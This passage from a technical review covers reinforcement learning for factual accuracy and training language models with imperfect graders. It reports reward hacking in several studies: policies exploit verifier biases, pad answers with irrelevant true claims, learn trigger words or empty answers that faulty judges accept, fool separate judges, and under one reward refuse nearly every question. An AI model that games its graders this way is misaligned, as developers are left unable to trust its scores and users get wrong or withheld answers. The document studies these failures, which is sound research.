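| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

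Using the judge of overall quality as the training reward made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The comparison with VeriScore is less fair to the claim-by-claim method than it looks, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe that reward as VeriScore alone, apparently without the relevance bonus. Its poor result on AlpacaEval therefore shows a weakness that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found and tried to fix.

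The binary reward removes the incentive for filler, because adding a true sentence never raises the score. It rewards brevity instead. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing and the claims are independent, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time, while one with five claims passes 77% of the time. "I don't know" always passes and earns as much as a correct answer, so the reward alone never favors answering over abstaining.

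The KL penalty keeps the policy answering. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is otherwise wrong. With a small β, the best policy under the penalty almost never gives a wrong answer but keeps the four-to-one ratio of correct answers to abstentions, so it is right about 80% of the time. It can only do this if it can learn which answer is correct for that question. On a new question about an unfamiliar subject, it can at most carry over the tendency to abstain.

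The trained model did abstain much more. The shares below follow from the paper's error rates and its accuracy on attempted questions.

| Questions | Stage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short factual questions) | before | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| | after | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | before | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| | after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on these two sets, but these are percentage-point differences. The relative reductions were 62% and 43%. The model lost few correct answers, and when told to answer every question it was as accurate as before, so the training had not erased the facts. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

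The finding that the model kept its other skills calls for more caution. In one experiment, a policy trained with β = 0.001 learned to write brief, uninformative answers, while one trained with β = 0.003 did not. The main 8B model used the lower value. To limit the damage, the researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the general tests. The tests that show little loss of ability therefore also helped determine when training ended. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it gives weaker evidence about the reward's effects than a run of fixed length would.

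Other reward designs failed for different reasons. A 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier let the policy exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy wrote true but less relevant statements.

### Three openings for error

The verifier is instructed to give a score of 1 to information that is missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. If a policy invents a name for the lighthouse's first keeper and no saved page mentions the keeper, the invented name passes. VeriScore instead counts unsupported claims as false, much as Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model gave low scores to unfamiliar claims.

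Scoring the whole answer limits the harm from false claims that the passages fail to expose. If the passages expose each false claim with a 50% chance, independently of the others, an answer with one false claim passes half the time, but an answer with five passes only 3% of the time. An answer with a single obscure error is still likely to pass, and when few documents cover a subject, all five errors may go unnoticed together. There is some evidence that the policy did not simply switch to claims that nobody could check. The final evaluation of long answers required support for each claim, a stricter standard than the reward used, and unsupported claims in biographies fell from about 21 to 5.

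The choice of prompts leaves another gap in the training. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded every prompt for which they found fewer than three documents, reasoning that the verifier would have too little evidence. This avoids rewarding many fabricated claims, but it also removes the subjects on which a model is most likely to fabricate, so the policy has to generalise to them from better-documented ones. The policy improved on WildHallucinations, which emphasises rare subjects. This suggests that it generalises to some extent, though the evaluators needed documents to score those answers too. Three pages may also share a single source, since synthetic pages can all repeat one original.

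How the researchers found the documents creates a subtler problem. They searched Google with what the paper calls the "ground-truth response" to each prompt. WildChat consists of people's conversations with OpenAI models, so this response most likely came from one of those models, though the paper doesn't say so. The verifier doesn't treat the response as the truth, but the response determines which pages the verifier uses. If it describes a different lighthouse with the same name, the search may return pages about that lighthouse, and a correct answer from the policy will seem to contradict them. If the response doesn't mention the keeper, the pages may not either, and any name the policy invents will pass.

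### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with both kinds of reward. Their score, also based on VeriScore, combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target for each set of questions. These are averages over five sets:

| Model | No further training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
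| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama improved by more than six points with either reward, but Qwen3-8B, the main model in the original study of the binary reward, hardly changed. Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before training it with the binary reward and 40.1 after. A policy that drops false claims and keeps true ones should score much higher. With a target of 20 claims, the original study's figures for biographies would imply a rise from roughly 31 to 48. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune these baselines, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Still, the size of the original improvement apparently depends on conditions that they did not recreate.

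In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test and had no method of their own to promote. They reproduced five methods, first matching each original setup as closely as they could and then using a shared setup. The five include Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' claim-by-claim reward, which the paper calls FactGRPO, but not the binary reward.

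| Method | What held up in the original setup | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: DPO on pairs ranked for factuality | Biographies were more factual than after ordinary DPO, by 2.6 points (published: 5.6) | The claim of no loss in helpfulness: a win rate of 37.7%, not 51.2% |
| FactAlign: labels for answers and sentences | The released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points | A retrained version scored 2.6 points below its starting model |
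| KnowRL: rewards for correct answers, refusals and factual reasoning | The released model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% | It declined 93% of questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 |
| FactGRPO: the claim-by-claim reward | Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points (published: 21.2) | The number of supported claims fell |
| FAITH: rewards based on an estimate of what the model knows | Small gains on two of four datasets | The model almost never refused, even on questions it was estimated not to know |

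None of the methods reproduced in full. The evidence is weakest against the claim-by-claim reward, because Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that the run is more a test of the reduced training budget than of the method.

For the shared test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and scored it on biographies, other requests for facts and two sets of short questions. With two minor exceptions, no method was significantly better than the original model. FAITH's biographies had high precision because they were only about one short sentence long. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1, when irrelevant claims were removed, but this gain was no longer significant when the target number of claims was slightly higher.

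FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Almost all of that drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, which had already lowered accuracy to 23.6% before training with the reward began. Most other changes in the study also came from the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning or preference training added little. Each method had only one training run on the shared setup, and all runs used small adapters, so longer training could still have larger effects.

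### Credit for format, length and brevity

Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The rewards did not broadly agree with one another or with the benchmarks, as they should if they measured factuality. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest only because the other models' answers lacked the required format and so received −1.

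KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. In four of the reproduction runs, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. This did not happen in a run that used the original learning rate and a preliminary round of fine-tuning. On requests for long answers, which have no reference answer for this reward to check against, the model trained with KnowRL made more claims than the untrained model, and a smaller share of them were supported.

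FAITH shortened the average biography from 274 words to 3. Supervised training on short quiz answers explains this better than rewards that favour brevity, to which Amatya and colleagues attribute it. According to their appendix, the answers were already three words long after the supervised training, before the policy received any reward.

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one policy produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. That run omitted the relevance bonus by mistake, but a second run that included it produced similar behaviour.

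The reward gives credit for filler, but the policy did not write more of it after this short training run. The untrained model's biographies contained about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims each, and FactGRPO's contained about 1.1, so the filler came from the untrained model. The original experiments are better evidence that longer training makes the problem worse, because their win rate fell as the measured precision rose.

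The scores are also uncertain. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's results. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Used as a reward, it would therefore seldom credit unsupported claims but would often penalise supported ones, which could teach a policy to leave out true details. The two researchers judged claims only by the retrieved pages, so the 97% could include false claims copied from inaccurate pages.

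## Training with graders whose error rates are known

Amatya and colleagues had to label claims by hand to estimate VeriScore's error rates. Errors are easier to measure in mathematics and programming, where answer keys or unit tests (short checks that compare a program's output with the expected one) grade almost perfectly. Researchers can add errors to those grades at a chosen rate, train a policy on the altered grades, and use the original grades to measure how much the errors harm the policy's performance.

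### How error rates set the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors should do under GRPO. The direction of training depends on one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is negative if the grader accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

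Suppose the policy answers a certain prompt wrongly with probability *p*. The derivation has four steps:

1. A right answer earns the true-positive rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The gap between them is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. The gap becomes J/σ.
3. The policy's leaning towards wrong answers is the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raising the log odds slightly raises the log probability of a wrong answer in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers that of a right answer in proportion to *p*. Averaged over both, a training step changes the log odds in proportion to −*p*(1 − *p*)J/σ.
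4. A small change in the log odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, this gives

rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives each kind of answer, so the sign of J determines which kind becomes more common. If a grader accepts a lighthouse's true height 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the false height becomes rarer. If the two rates are equal, the proportions change only by chance. If the grader accepts the false height more often than the true one, the false height eventually replaces the true one.

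The formula assumes that training on one prompt does not change the answers to another. It also assumes small training steps, rewards of 0 or 1, and grading errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. If J changes during training, the formula gives only the current direction. If the policy never gives a right answer, training has none to reinforce, even with a perfect grader.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, grader errors slow training but do not change where it ends. This no longer holds when training includes a KL penalty. In the standard solution, training then multiplies the starting odds of a wrong answer by exp(−J/β). If the odds start even and β is 0.25, a perfect grader (J = 1) leaves 1.8% of answers wrong, while a grader with J = 0.5 leaves 11.9% wrong, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with a KL penalty has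 a different form, but the share of wrong answers still settles at a level that depends on J.

### Tolerance of random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and flipped individual grades at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

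| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose with J and fell below its starting level only when J was negative. But it fell much faster than the formula predicts. At the starting accuracy, a grader with J = −0.1 should push the model towards wrong answers less than a tenth as strongly as a perfect grader pushes it towards right ones, yet accuracy fell further with that grader than it rose with the perfect one. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write answers over the length limit. The training software gave these no reward, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

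The runs also cannot show that noisy training reaches the same end point, because they all stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the theory's predictions for late training, but the theory predicts that a grader without false negatives does better at that stage, and here it did worse. Early training offers a better explanation. Most answers were wrong at first, so a grader with many false positives rewarded most of each group and gave right answers only a small advantage.

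Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each. They selected prompts at random, at a chosen rate, and inverted every test result for all the answers to those prompts. At a flip rate of *e*, J is 1 − 2*e*. On 90 other problems, the model scored 89.0% after training without flips and within one point of that at flip rates up to 20%. It scored two points lower at 30% and much lower at 40%. The title overstates the evidence, since the 95% interval at a rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general threshold.

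The arrangement of a grader's errors also affects training, and J does not measure it. At a flip rate of 10%, J is 0.8 whether the researchers flip whole groups or individual test results. Flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while flipping individual results lowered it to 85.4%. If all the answers in a group pass, flipping the whole group makes them all fail, so their rewards stay equal. Flipping one result gives a correct answer a lower reward than the rest, and training then makes that answer less likely.

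Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so a prompt that got a wrong grade once usually got correct ones later, whereas a grader that has learned a false fact makes the same mistake every time. In two further runs, where language models predicted the test results instead, the policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the weaker grader clearly did more harm than most of the random errors.

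In a survey of 58 studies published up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi report a case of even greater tolerance. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. J is −1 on a question whose rewards are flipped, so if training on one question didn't affect the others, the policy would learn to answer the flipped questions wrongly. But methods of solving problems carry over between questions, so the correct rewards on the other 60% probably outweighed the flipped ones.

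This tolerance did not extend to Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although an average J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Qwen models may also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

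In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that a training set that earlier work treated as entirely wrong also contained correct answers. After they rechecked the data, training on wrong reference answers left a model 8–10% less accurate in mathematics than training on correct ones. Real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% in a task that involves turning questions into database queries.

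Even these losses are smaller than the formula predicts. If every reference answer is wrong, a checker that compares answers with the reference never accepts a correct one, so J cannot be positive and accuracy should not improve on those prompts. The models may still have learned habits that helped on other questions, such as stating answers in the required format.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

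Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's errors random if it is equally likely to reject any right answer, and equally likely to accept any wrong one, whatever the prompt. Errors are systematic if they depend on the prompt and the answer, such as on the answer's wording. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such wording, so the grader's error rates can change during training. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

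Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with a perfect grader. The researchers then inserted different errors:

| Inserted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Right answers in a common format rejected | slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
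| Right answers in English rejected | a long delay, then improvement |
| Wrong answers close to the right number accepted | improvement stopped early |
| Any answer with a certain word accepted | a plateau or a collapse, depending on the word |

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm. When the grader rejected answers in English, it failed nearly every correct answer at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both could then improve at arithmetic. A model can recover this way only if it can avoid triggering the error. Rewording won't help if the grader rejects every answer on a subject.

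False positives did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with one trigger word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect grader. The models learned the behaviour that usually came with the word, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise unchanged answers. The less harmful word mostly came with ordinary calculations, while the other came with made-up results in place of a calculation.

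Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, the average relative score that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

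J measured at the start of training may not reveal this danger. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain a trigger, and 5% of those are right, while 22% of the rest are. If the grader accepts every right answer and every answer with the trigger, its false-positive rate is 12% and J is 0.88. But answers with the trigger are always rewarded, compared with only 22% of answers without it. If the policy learns the trigger before it learns arithmetic, accuracy falls towards 5%. Once every answer contains the trigger, the grader accepts everything, so its false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0.

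Training with a grader that has a lower initial error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number initially made fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. The one-sided error probably taught them to aim consistently too high or too low.

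When the perfect grader was used for one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the run that had collapsed needed it for half the steps. Even then, the triggers usually remained in the answers. The policy learned to combine them with correct calculations, so the faulty grader accepted everything and the policy could still learn arithmetic only from the perfect grader's steps.

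These triggers were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real judges. In one experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. But not every systematic error becomes exploitable. In another study, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong solutions, which inflated the training reward but did not lower accuracy on other problems. These false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

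### A blind spot for obscure facts

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate how an average can hide a failure. A grader checks answers to factual questions, and its error rates depend on the subject:

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subjects | 80% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Obscure subjects | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
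| Average | 100% | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Training pushes the model towards wrong answers on obscure prompts, even though the average J of 0.67 would lead us to expect training to work well. A grader could have these error rates if it accepted almost any definite answer about an unfamiliar subject and slightly favoured a common mistake over the correct answer.

Suppose the policy initially answers 70% of questions on well-known subjects correctly and 20% of those on obscure ones, for 60% overall. Under the formula, the push on obscure prompts is only about a fifteenth as strong at first, so the damage would build up slowly. If training continued to the formula's end point, the policy would get every well-known question right and every obscure one wrong. Overall accuracy would rise to 80%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would see steady progress.

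Even a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" would not stop the policy from learning to give wrong answers on obscure subjects, because those answers receive an average reward of 0.95.

Some real graders have a negative J on difficult questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and is equal to (1 + J)/2. On hard language-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so J was negative. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65% for the better judges, a J of about 0.3.

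Knowing the average error rates would not fix the example. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose this correction:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

If the errors are random, the corrected score averages 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. With the average rates above, a right answer to an obscure question would score (0.90 − 0.27)/0.67, or 0.94, and a wrong one would score 1.01, so training would still favour the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates vary between prompts, their formulas correct only an average and leave some bias.

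A separate correction for obscure prompts fails for another reason, which is that the method requires a positive J and J for these prompts is −0.05. Dividing by it would give each acceptance a reward of −1 and each rejection a reward of 19, so a few rejections would dominate training. Cai and colleagues' other correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small model. This correction also assumes that error rates are the same for all prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed on wrong reference answers based on a model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

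### Why one audit is not enough

A developer could look for the blind spot by measuring J separately on obscure prompts. To distinguish a J of −0.05 from zero with about 95% confidence, the developer would need roughly 220 right answers and 220 wrong ones from that group. Only 4% of the answers in the example are right answers to obscure questions, so a random sample would need about 5,500 answers. Deliberately choosing obscure prompts would reduce that number, but the developer would have to know which subjects are obscure to the grader.

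The result would also apply only to the policy that wrote those answers. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. J cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers a grader rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model's answers and 0.17 for the stronger model's. Weaker models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake. The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

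The comparison involves different models, so it does not show how much a grader's accuracy would fall as one policy improves. Training runs also suggest that graders become less accurate as a policy is trained. In Wen and colleagues' study, people accepted a larger share of the reading model's wrong answers after training. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge sometimes credited an answer with meeting criteria it had not previously met, and the share of these new credits that were mistaken rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

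A grader's error rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the false-negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was wrong more often on hard problems. An audit on easy questions would therefore miss most of the false negatives that appear when a developer moves to harder ones.

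Even a second audit can come too early to catch a policy exploiting its grader's errors. In another study in the survey, researchers deliberately gave judges biases, and policies exploited six of the eight after 68 to 478 training steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Checks in between would also let a developer stop training before the policy has learned much from the errors.

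### From mathematics and code to facts and preferences

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Plesner and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on the science questions in GPQA, where it scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups flipped. The test has 198 questions, so the last two scores differ by less than one question, and each comes from a single run. The flips were also random, so the result provides little evidence about a grader that repeatedly gets the same facts wrong.

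Training may tolerate less grader error on factual questions than on mathematics problems, because facts have less in common. A policy rewarded correctly on 60% of algebra questions can learn a method that also works on the other 40%, but correct rewards for questions about famous buildings do not teach it the height of an obscure lighthouse. Habits such as guessing or abstaining can still spread to new questions, as refusals did in Yue's experiments after a judge rejected nearly every right answer in one category.

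Those experiments are also the closest test of a factual blind spot, though none of the experiments with inserted errors described here made a grader reliable on common facts and unreliable on obscure ones while keeping its average J high. The formula predicts the direction of training on the obscure prompts, but it is unknown how far the damage would spread to new questions.

Part of the derivation also applies to preference training. A reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, so the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones replaces J. In the earlier example, hurried labellers left the confident false height of 31 metres 0.24 points ahead, so the difference is −0.24 and GRPO would push the policy towards that answer. A policy can exploit the labellers' preference for confident wording in the same way it can exploit a trigger word.

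The calculation requires knowing which answers are right, but many preferences concern qualities such as tone or helpfulness that have no answer key. For these, researchers have to use a stronger judge or a group of people as the standard, and the policy may learn to mislead them too. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with reasoning models as judges and also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality. They also point out that no theory yet covers exploitable errors under GRPO, so a developer cannot calculate in advance how many such errors a preference grader can make before training fails.
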